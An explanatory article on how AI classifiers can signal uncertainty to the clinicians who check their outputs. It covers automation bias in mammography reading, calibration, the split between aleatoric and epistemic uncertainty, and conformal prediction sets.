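# Showing uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs to the people who oversee AI predictions

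## Why people checking AI predictions need signals of uncertainty

An uncertainty signal accompanies an AI system's prediction and indicates how far to trust it. It can be a percentage, a range, a short list of possible answers, or a warning that the input looks unlike the data the system learned from. The methods for computing these signals come from statistics and machine learning, while psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers measure how people respond to them. Many of these AI systems are classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories. Often a person must choose which of a classifier's outputs to act on, and some AI laws require this oversight for high-risk uses. An ordinary classifier gives that person little help, because it returns a category for every input, including inputs its training did not prepare it for.

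### Wrong reassurance in breast screening

In breast screening, clinicians called readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide which women to recall for further tests. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's NHS screening programme judge the same 60 mammograms twice, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious regions. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked. Of the cancers that the software had missed, readers caught a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the software.

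Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second on those 14 cases with the software and 0.47 without it, which may explain the missed lesions. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib attributes the misses to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

On the 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy cases that a reader clears, rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. The readers caught fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women, but this could also have happened because they recalled fewer women in the second round, and the unaided round always came first. The gaze data weigh against that explanation, since gaze changed only where the software was wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes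 the work as a pilot. The readers had little experience with AI, and the software erred on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than would be acceptable in a clinic, so the 39% does not estimate everyday performance. The pilot does show that experienced readers who see a wrong AI output can miss cancers that they catch on their own.

Other experiments had similar results. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product, and made 12 of the last 40 ratings wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the ratings were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a Milan study in which readers followed deliberately false advice in about a third of cases.

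The software helps on the whole, so ignoring it would be a poor remedy. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), reports a study in which AI support raised radiologists' accuracy in detecting breast cancer. The readers lacked a way to tell, case by case, when to set the software aside. In an RSNA release, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output.

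### What a probability means

A skin-diagnosis classifier, for example, receives a photograph of a mark on the skin and chooses among eight diagnoses, such as melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and the ordinary mole. Many teams built such classifiers for a public contest in 2019, which Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. The organisers supplied 25,331 training photographs. More than half showed moles, while the rarest diagnoses had fewer than 300 photographs each, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*.

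A neural network for this task typically computes a raw score for each diagnosis. It then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the eight predicted probabilities are positive and add up to 100%. The largest probability usually serves as the confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely its prediction is to be right.

Whether that number deserves its name is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Take 100 predictions that each carry a confidence score of 80%. If 80 turn out right, the classifier is calibrated at that level. If only 60 do, it is overconfident, and a doctor who takes the score at face value will accept twice as many errors as expected. Developers can measure the gap on labelled cases kept out of training and then correct for it. Hüllermeier (2022),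 in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a predicted 0.6 that really means 0.3. Some products display scores that were never probabilities at all. An output of 87 from mammography software is not an 87% chance of cancer, warns the breast radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, but a doctor has to decide which individual predictions to check. A classifier that gave every photograph a confidence score of 80%, and was right on 80% of them, would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help the doctor decide. The scores must also be lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones.

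### Three photographs with the same score

A model's confidence can be low because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model hasn't learned enough to predict it (epistemic uncertainty). More or better data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more examples of the same kind would not remove aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but could look up the word in a dictionary.

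Bayesian statisticians often object that the distinction makes no difference to a person who must decide now, since only the total probability affects the decision. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree when the choice is forced, but answer that people can often refuse or delay a decision, or reduce the uncertainty first. A doctor with a doubtful photograph can usually do all of these, and the right step depends on the cause of the doubt.

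Suppose, then, that the classifier gives "melanoma, 55%" for three different photographs.

The first photograph shows a mole with some features of melanoma. The training set contained many melanomas and many harmless moles, but borderline cases of the two look alike. The uncertainty is therefore mostly aleatoric, and ten thousand more photographs would barely change the score. The doctor should accept the ambiguity and weigh the odds of a missed melanoma against those of an unnecessary biopsy. A different kind of information, such as a biopsy result, may still help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature to the description of each case can make two overlapping classes separable. Uncertainty estimates do respond to borderline cases. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) set aside 3,289 skin photographs whose diagnosis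 was officially indeterminate. It measured entropy, which is higher when the predicted probabilities are spread more evenly over the diagnoses. All five methods tested gave the indeterminate photographs a higher average entropy than the ordinary test photographs.

The second photograph shows a rare type of lesion, with only a handful of examples in the training set. The 55% is therefore based on little evidence, and a classifier with slightly different training data might have given 20% or 90%. This uncertainty is epistemic, and the doctor should seek someone who has seen the lesion before. Rare conditions are common when taken together. In the dataset used in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), 26 frequent conditions made up about 80% of cases, and many rare ones made up the rest. When Combalia and colleagues tested diseases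 that were entirely absent from the training data, dermatologists did better than the algorithms but still identified only 26% of the images correctly, compared with 6%. The 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% of those images as malignant, which in a clinic would have led to many needless biopsies.

The third photograph shows a bedsheet, because somebody pressed the button too early. The eight probabilities still add up to 100%, although none of the eight diagnoses applies. The doctor should discard the output and take another picture. A low score would give the doctor a reason to look again, but the model won't necessarily produce one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two mistakes by a well-known image classifier, which labelled one picture "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and another "stone wall" with 88%.

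The bedsheet is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which means it comes from a different distribution than the training data. A skin disease missing from the training set is also OOD. Guha Roy and colleagues describe unseen diseases as harder to detect than non-skin or poor-quality pictures, because they differ only subtly from known diseases. Developers can add a detector that computes a separate score for unfamiliarity. Distribution shift is the broader term for a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use, as when a clinic buys a new camera or serves different patients. In the 2019 contest, the best algorithm reached 82.0% balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on each diagnosis) on photographs from an established benchmark, but 58.8% on a Barcelona collection meant to resemble everyday practice. Combalia and colleagues attribute part of the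 drop to shifted distributions and diseases absent from the training data. Some of it probably reflects harder pictures, since both collections had contributed training photographs.

A single confidence score doesn't show why a model is uncertain about the mole, the rare lesion or the bedsheet, so some systems also report the cause. *MelanomaNet* (2025) describes a skin classifier that runs ten times on each photograph with random parts of the network switched off. It flags predictions whose entropy exceeds a threshold, and divides the uncertainty into aleatoric (from ambiguity in the data) and epistemic (from gaps in what the model has learned). It is doubtful how far a doctor can rely on that division, because the result varies with the method used. On the same test set, Koole and colleagues found that this method attributed 39% of the uncertainty to the epistemic part, while a group of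 separately trained networks attributed 16% and a third method under 3%.

### From an estimate to a better decision

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decision follows the system's advice. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, as the readers apparently did with the missed cancers, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Measuring reliance takes care because a person who agrees with the system may have reached the same answer alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that some researchers therefore record a first answer before showing the advice and count how often people switch.

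Most arrangements in which people check AI predictions are set up in the hope of complementary performance, where the person and the system together do better than either alone. In the notation of *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), where L is error, this means L(team) < min(L(person), L(AI)).

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that this overall loss disappears when counting only the studies from 2022–23. Combinations gained where people outperformed the AI and lost where the AI outperformed people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020)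 suggests this is because an AI that is far more accurate than the person leaves few cases where the person could add anything. AI systems have improved a great deal since those experiments, so by this reasoning people now have less room to help, and it is more important that they step in on the right cases.

An uncertainty signal helps people checking AI predictions only if the estimate is accurate, the system displays it, they understand it, and they have a better alternative to following the AI's advice. Different kinds of evidence bear on each of these conditions.

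In the skin-lesion study by Koole and colleagues, withholding the most uncertain 20% of predictions cut the error rate on the rest from 7.4% to 2.5% for the best of the five methods. But the uncertainty signal was unreliable on photographs that nearly every model got wrong, where entropy dipped and overconfidence peaked. A doctor who checked only the high-entropy cases would miss those errors.

Most skin-lesion systems give a label or a probability with no indication of its reliability, according to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*. The mammography software in the NHS experiment scored regions from 0 to 100 but marked only those that scored 10 or more, so the person reading the mammogram couldn't tell a region that scored 9 from one that scored 0.

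Researchers need interviews and controlled experiments to find out whether people understand a warning. People may notice one without learning where it applies. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding that hedged wording made users less confident and less willing to accept answers but did not improve accuracy.

Handing uncertain cases to a doctor reduces errors only if the doctor does better on them than the classifier. The skin-lesion classifier errs on 7.4% of all cases and 2.5% of the 80% it keeps, so it must err on about 27% of the cases it hands over. A doctor who errs on 10% of those brings the overall error rate down to 4%, while one who errs on 40% raises it to 10%. Koole and colleagues had no clinician read the uncertain cases, so nobody knows which error rate is more realistic. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment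 by Zhang and colleagues in which displaying confidence failed to improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Only experiments that score the final decision, or hospital records that compare doctor and system on the same patients, can show whether handing cases over reduces errors.

A few studies have tested how uncertainty signals affect the accuracy of people checking AI predictions. At the Radiological Society's meeting in late 2026, the breast radiologist Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented mammography software that sorts its outputs into three zones: reliable positives, reliable negatives, and an uncertain zone in which radiologists should rely on their own assessment. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that mean sensitivity was 95% with the zones, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% unaided, while specificity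 did not differ significantly. About a third of the unaided "no cancer" verdicts were wrong, so the test set must have held far more cancers than ordinary screening. Bahl has called for larger reader studies and for validation in more diverse screening populations.

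## The theory of separating randomness from lack of knowledge

A single set of probabilities, such as one that includes "melanoma, 55%", cannot show how much evidence it is based on. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that a system with a single predictive distribution treats that distribution as exact, so its epistemic uncertainty, the part due to lack of knowledge, is zero by construction. To represent this uncertainty, theorists use many candidate models instead of one and give each a weight.

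### A distribution over models

Here, a model is one rule for turning a photograph into probabilities, such as a neural network with all its numerical settings fixed. Training data rarely determine a single rule, because many networks can fit the same photographs about equally well and still give different probabilities for a new one.

Bayesian statisticians start with a weight for each model, multiply it by the probability that the model assigns to the training data, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This raises the weight of models that fit the data well. For a new case, the system's prediction is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. The calculation can't be done exactly for large neural networks, so developers approximate it, often with a small group of separately trained networks called an ensemble.

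Averaging the predictions of candidate models discards information about how much they differ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare being certain that a coin is fair with knowing nothing about its bias, so that every bias is equally plausible. In both cases, the average prediction is a 50% probability of heads. The cases differ only in how widely the candidate models spread around that average, and the standard decompositions measure this spread.

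### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If outcome y has probability p(y), then

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over all outcomes and the unit is the bit. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

Now let M equally weighted models give the predictions p₁ to p_M for one case, and call their average p̄. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far model m lies from the average, and is zero when they coincide:

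D(pₘ, p̄) = Σ pₘ(y) log₂ pₘ(y) − Σ pₘ(y) log₂ p̄(y)

The first sum is minus the entropy of model m. In the second sum, averaging over the models turns pₘ(y) into p̄(y), so that the second term becomes the entropy of the average prediction. The average divergence therefore equals H(p̄) minus the average of the H(pₘ), or, rearranged:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + average divergence

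The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy serves as the aleatoric part because choosing one model leaves only the randomness which that model predicts. It is an average because nobody knows which model to choose. The last term, called mutual information, is the epistemic part. It equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the outcome from learning the right model. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this decomposition as arguably the most common entropy-based approach in machine learning.

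Take two models that choose only between melanoma and a harmless mole:

| Probability of melanoma from the two models | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 70% and 30% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 99% and 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

A doctor who sees only the confidence score sees "melanoma, 50%" in every row. When both models give 50%, they agree, and more training photographs of the same kind would not help. When one gives 99% and the other gives 1%, at least one is badly wrong, and more data should show which. When they give 70% and 30%, they are 40 percentage points apart, but the formula attributes only an eighth of the uncertainty to their disagreement.

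### Splitting the variance

When the prediction is a number, such as a patient's days in hospital, variance usually takes the place of entropy. The law of total variance gives the split:

total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means

To see why, we can split an outcome's difference from the overall mean into two parts: the outcome's difference from its own model's mean, and that mean's difference from the overall mean. Squaring their sum and averaging gives the average square of each part plus a cross term. The cross term is zero because the outcomes under each model average to that model's mean.

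Suppose two models both predict 10 days with a standard deviation of 5. The total variance is 25, all of it aleatoric. If instead one model predicts 6 days and the other 14, each with a standard deviation of 3, the aleatoric part is 9 and the epistemic part is 16. The total is again 25, so both pairs would be displayed as "10 days, give or take 5".

### What counts as random depends on the setting

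Suppose a genetic test would settle the diagnosis in the earlier example, where both models gave 50%. If developers add the test result to each photograph but have only a few tested patients to learn from, one model may give 99% and the other 1%. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but 0.92 of it has moved from the aleatoric to the epistemic part. Once the training set includes enough tested patients, the models will converge and the uncertainty will disappear. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that extra features generally reduce aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a richer description takes more data to learn from. Weytjens (2025), in *Uncertainty*, gives a medical example in which test results seem to vary at random until the model also receives the patient's age, other illnesses and time since infection.

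Numbers that seem completely unpredictable may follow a rule the observer doesn't know. Hüllermeier gives a list that begins 116, 304, 194, 341 and looks like noise. Each number is the remainder when 237 times the previous number is divided by 971, so someone who knows the rule has no uncertainty about what comes next.

The choice of model class also affects how certain a prediction appears. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, each candidate model is a rectangle that classifies the points inside it as positive. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all the rectangles that fit the data agree on two of three new points. If the rectangles may also tilt, those that fit the data disagree on all three. The data are the same in both cases, so the certainty about the two points came from assuming that the sides were parallel to the axes.

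*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accordingly calls the boundary "a modeling decision about where to stop refining".

### Whether mutual information measures ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the algebra of the entropy split but dispute that its two parts measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, and show that mutual information lacks some of them. For example, the measure should be highest when the system has learned nothing. When there are two possible outcomes, Bayesians usually represent that state by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Mutual information is then only 0.28 bits of the 1-bit total, and the other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric, although the system has no data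 from which to estimate randomness.

Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when only two models remain, one predicting melanoma with certainty and the other a harmless mole. Yet reaching that state takes a lot of information, because every probability between 0% and 100% must be ruled out. Mutual information also changes when a belief shifts without widening. It is 0.04 bits for a belief spread evenly from 30% to 70%, but 0.08 bits for one spread evenly from 45% to 85%. Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the paper, concludes that mutual information measures conflict between models more than it measures ignorance.

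The formula does, however, measure how much of the uncertainty about the patient would disappear if we learned which model is right. If there are two models, each certain of the opposite outcome, learning which one is right would remove all of it. If every probability is equally plausible, the right model probably lies somewhere in the middle, and learning it would leave most of the uncertainty in place. So 0.28 is sensible for someone who actually believes that all probabilities are equally likely. Wimmer and colleagues object that the even spread is often used to represent having no belief at all, and that a probability distribution cannot show which of the two is meant.

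They also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. Before any data arrive, an ideal measure would put both the total and the epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting the epistemic uncertainty from the total leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the outcome is a coin toss. At best, the difference is a lower bound on the true randomness.

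In their experiments, the estimates of the two parts did get mixed up. As they enlarged the training sets from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three out of four cases, although the images were no less ambiguous. They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. One method assigned almost all the added uncertainty to the epistemic part, as theory would suggest, while an ensemble raised both parts. The total uncertainty rose sensibly in most tests, so the weakness was mainly in how the methods divided it between the two parts.

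### Whether two categories are enough

Other critics object to the division itself. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collect seven schools of thought whose definitions conflict. When two models remain plausible and are certain of opposite answers, researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement consider it maximal, while those who count the plausible models consider it close to minimal. A third group defines it by how near the new case is to the training data, so they couldn't judge this example without knowing that distance.

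The schools also disagree about aleatoric uncertainty. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves an error that more data can't remove, so some researchers call it aleatoric. Others call it epistemic, because a curved model would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite Mucsányi and colleagues, who found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of many methods. With these methods, showing a doctor both estimates gives little more information than showing one.

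Randomness and lack of knowledge are even harder to separate in conversation. If a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, the chatbot cannot give one date without knowing the country. Its uncertainty is irreducible given the question as typed, but it can reduce that uncertainty by asking which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore want research on missing information and follow-up questions instead of on splitting uncertainty into two numbers.

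Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the test data, the average entropy of the current models, and the entropy that would remain after infinite training, all of which can differ. They instead start from a decision and the loss that each possible mistake would cause, and define uncertainty as the lowest loss the decision-maker can expect, given current beliefs. This definition gives variance if the loss is the squared error of a single guess, and entropy if the loss is the standard logarithmic penalty for predicted probabilities. The reducible part of uncertainty is the expected fall in that loss as new data arrive, which depends on how the system learns and what data it collects.

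In this framework, mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty infinite data would remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the estimate could be far off even for very simple models, and that it improved with more data. Still, models learned more when researchers used mutual information, rather than total entropy, to choose which cases to label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute this to mutual information being more closely tied to what a model learns from the next example than to what it would learn in the long run.

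Defenders of the division accept much of this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman already held that the two terms depend on context and that a clear split requires a fixed set of features, outcomes and candidate models. Asking the chatbot's user a question changes that setting, so the split can change without contradiction. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the division in a similar way, defining aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities given the available features. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reports a recent reply by Sale, Hüllermeier and others that the distinction is sound and the problem lies in the current mathematics.

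One fix is to represent ignorance as an unweighted set of possible distributions. A larger set then means less knowledge, and complete ignorance no longer looks like a belief that all possibilities are equally likely. But Wimmer and colleagues warn that such sets do not necessarily make it easier to measure uncertainty and split it into randomness and lack of knowledge.

Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful for choosing training data and for conveying the rough purpose of a method, provided that authors define them. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about whether general-purpose numbers can separate randomness from lack of knowledge. The distinction hardly matters for some decisions. Weytjens points out that a self-driving car should return control to the driver whether the cause is sudden snow or an unfamiliar object. Knowing the cause is more useful to a doctor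 with several possible next steps, though only experiments can show whether people act on it.

### When every model makes the same mistake

The epistemic part of both decompositions compares the candidate models only with each other, not with the truth. Suppose the length of a hospital stay follows a curve, but every model in an ensemble is a straight line. Patients of a certain kind always stay exactly 10 days, and every model predicts 6. Each model also estimates a variance from its errors on the training data, and an error of 4 days gives a variance of 16. Both decompositions then give an aleatoric part of 16 and an epistemic part of 0. Yet these stays are not random, and a better model would remove the whole error.

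Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into noise, squared bias (the error that the models share) and variance (the differences between models). The two-way split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty leaves out bias. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show that the bias inflates the aleatoric estimate while the epistemic estimate stays low. Alamri and colleagues derive a similar three-part formula for a wide family of losses. In their formula, too, one can compute the epistemic and aleatoric parts from the model alone, but computing the bias requires knowing the true distribution.

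Hüllermeier and Waegeman suggested in 2019 that the error from a wrong model class essentially disappears for models as flexible as modern neural networks, which can approximate almost any curve. Jiménez and colleagues, who include Waegeman, answer that such networks can still be biased, because bias also comes from limited data and from regularisation, the techniques that hold a network to simpler functions so that it does not memorise noise. Both push all the networks in an ensemble in the same direction.

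One experiment tested an ensemble of neural networks on artificial data with a rapidly varying curve and almost no noise on the left, and a simple curve with heavy noise on the right. On the left, the networks all failed to fit the curve and made similar errors, so the ensemble reported high aleatoric uncertainty despite the lack of noise, and low epistemic uncertainty even though its predictions were wrong. The same pattern appeared in a real dataset.

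An ensemble can also understate the variance. Its networks usually start from different random settings but learn from the same data, so their spread doesn't include how much the predictions would change with a different sample. To measure this missing variance, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 artificial datasets and trained 10 networks on each. The predictions of these 200 networks varied more than those of an ordinary ensemble of 10. Every other method they tested also gave epistemic estimates that were too low.

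Shared error is a plausible explanation for why entropy dipped on the skin photographs that nearly every model in the study by Koole and colleagues got wrong. Networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same misleading cue, and they also share a list of diagnoses. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* describes a third kind of uncertainty, called ontological, which is doubt about whether the categories, variables and model class are adequate. The photograph of the bedsheet is an example, because the list of diagnoses has no correct answer for it and reweighting the candidate models cannot add one.

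Agreement between models can therefore mislead a doctor about what to do next. High aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty estimates suggest that the case is inherently ambiguous, but a colleague might recognise the lesion at once. Jiménez and colleagues advise users in safety-critical work to treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and to check for bias separately, using labelled cases kept out of training or expert judgement.

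## The theory of prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction also relies on labelled cases kept out of training. It uses them to turn a classifier's probabilities into a prediction set, a list of possible answers such as "melanoma or ordinary mole". The developer chooses in advance the share of cases in which the list should contain the true answer, which is called the coverage. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) traces the study of prediction sets to the 1940s and dates the modern method to 1999.

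### Building a set

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. This method needs a trained classifier and a calibration set of n labelled cases not used in training.

1. For each calibration case, take the probability that the classifier gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. The result is a score, which is high when the true label fits badly.
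2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by the target coverage and round up. The score in that position is the threshold.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label, and keep each label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a clinic has 99 calibration photographs and wants 90% coverage. Since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.72, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.28. For a new photograph, the model gives probabilities of 0.55 for melanoma, 0.31 for an ordinary mole and 0.14 for a keratosis (a harmless growth), so the set is "melanoma or mole".

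Using n + 1 instead of n accounts for the new case. This hardly matters with hundreds of calibration cases, but it does with very few. With eight cases and a 90% target, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight, so the method has to return every label.

When the prediction is a number, the score can be the size of the error. If the 90th smallest error among 99 patients is 4 days, a prediction of 10 days in hospital becomes a range of 6 to 14 days. Every patient's range has the same width. Developers can vary the width by dividing each error by an uncertainty estimate, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions, so that patients whose predictions vary more across the ensemble get wider ranges.

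### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same population meet this condition. Because the classifier was fixed beforehand, the same calculation turns each case into a score, so the scores are exchangeable too.

Suppose the score of the new case's true label is ranked together with the 99 calibration scores, from smallest to largest, and no two scores are equal. The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true label is in the set exactly when its score is below the 90th smallest calibration score. This means that at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of coverage is therefore 90 in 100.

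For a target of 1 − α and n calibration cases, the same argument gives

1 − α ≤ probability of coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Tied scores can push coverage above the upper limit but not below the lower one. The proof doesn't require the classifier's probabilities to be accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even if the scores were random noise, the sets would contain randomly chosen labels, but enough of them to reach the target coverage. A poor classifier therefore produces long lists, and the guarantee alone doesn't make a list useful.

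The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn, so coverage with the one set it has may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that for independent cases without tied scores, coverage from one calibration set follows a beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. A clinic that wants to be nearly sure of at least 90% coverage can set a slightly higher target.

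### What an average can hide

Suppose nine-tenths of patients have common conditions and the rest have rare ones. If the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients with common conditions and 45% of those with rare ones, average coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The sets meet a 90% coverage guarantee, yet they omit the true diagnosis for most patients with rare conditions.

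The 90% describes the procedure over many cases, not the particular set on the doctor's screen. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a set containing diseases B and D at the 95% level as meaning that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call this kind of reading a mistake and compare it to a common misunderstanding of confidence intervals. In the clinic's example, if the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, the set "melanoma or mole" would contain the true diagnosis with probability 0.55 + 0.31 = 86%.

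A doctor might still use the length of the list as a warning, and *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang, 2026) gives some theoretical support for this. Zhang proves that when extra information shortens the sets, the reduction lies between two measures of the information gained, apart from error terms for calibration and the model. But length, like a single confidence score, doesn't show why the classifier is uncertain, so a borderline mole and a rare lesion can produce the same list.

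Prediction sets can also meet their coverage target without warning of most errors. Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, tested a classifier that correctly named the organ in 93.2% of 17,778 CT images. They set a 90% coverage target and tuned a conformal method to keep the sets small. Because single labels already met the target, the method gave more than one label for only 10 images, and just 6 of those 10 sets contained the right organ. Ten images are too few to estimate coverage well, but the larger problem is that a doctor would have received no warning about almost all of the classifier's errors.

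Octadion and colleagues then tuned the method to even out coverage across set sizes. The tuned method gave 1,244 images more than one label, and coverage was at least 94% in every size group. On a second dataset of tissue samples, coverage in one size group was still only 88%. The researchers describe the tuning as a heuristic that doesn't guarantee coverage for each group.

Very short lists can also mislead. If the clinic's classifier spreads its probability evenly over eight diagnoses, each gets 12.5%, below the 28% cut-off, so the set is empty. A doctor might not guess that an empty list means the classifier is extremely uncertain. Other scores reduce this problem. A common one adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the label in question, which gives melanoma 0.55, the mole 0.86 and the keratosis 1.00. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the simple score gives the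 smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy ones too often. The cumulative score is designed to avoid this imbalance.

### Why no method can guarantee every case

A doctor would rather have 90% coverage for each patient, given everything visible in that patient's photograph. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution when the same input practically never occurs twice, as is the case with photographs.

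A method that guarantees 90% coverage for each photograph in every possible world must include every label for every photograph at least 90% of the time. To see why, take any photograph and an absurd label for it. Imagine a second world that differs from ours only in that, with a tiny probability ε, a new case is this exact photograph and the absurd label is its true diagnosis. In that world, the method must include the absurd label for this photograph at least 90% of the time. But the chance that n cases drawn from the second world contain the photograph is at most nε, so the data usually look the same in both worlds, and the method must include the absurd label almost as often in ours. Since ε can be as small as we like, the 90% requirement holds in our world too. A method that ignored the photographs and returned all labels nine times out of ten and none the tenth time would meet the same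 guarantee.

The theorem applies only to methods that assume nothing about the data's distribution. A developer may assume that similar photographs have similar diagnoses, but coverage for each patient then depends on that assumption. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) looked for achievable guarantees that are stronger than average coverage but weaker than coverage for each individual. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that they found even relaxed versions of the individual guarantee inherently difficult to achieve.

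### Repairs and what they require

The simplest fix is to calibrate each group of patients separately, for example by giving children and adults their own thresholds. Developers must define the groups before calibration, know which group each new patient belongs to, and have enough labelled cases in every group. Coverage is then at least 90% within each group, though it is still an average over the patients in that group.

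Groups based on the diagnosis itself need a different procedure, because the doctor doesn't know the diagnosis yet. The procedure compares each candidate label with a threshold computed from calibration cases that truly had that label. This protects rare diseases, but at 90% coverage, a disease with fewer than nine calibration cases has no finite threshold, so it appears in every set.

None of these guarantees hold under distribution shift, because the new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. Octadion and colleagues also tried a simpler conformal method with the same 90% target, and it covered only 80.5% of the CT images and 73.0% of the tissue images. With thousands of images available for tuning and calibration, this shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the calibration images differed from the test images or the implementation was faulty.

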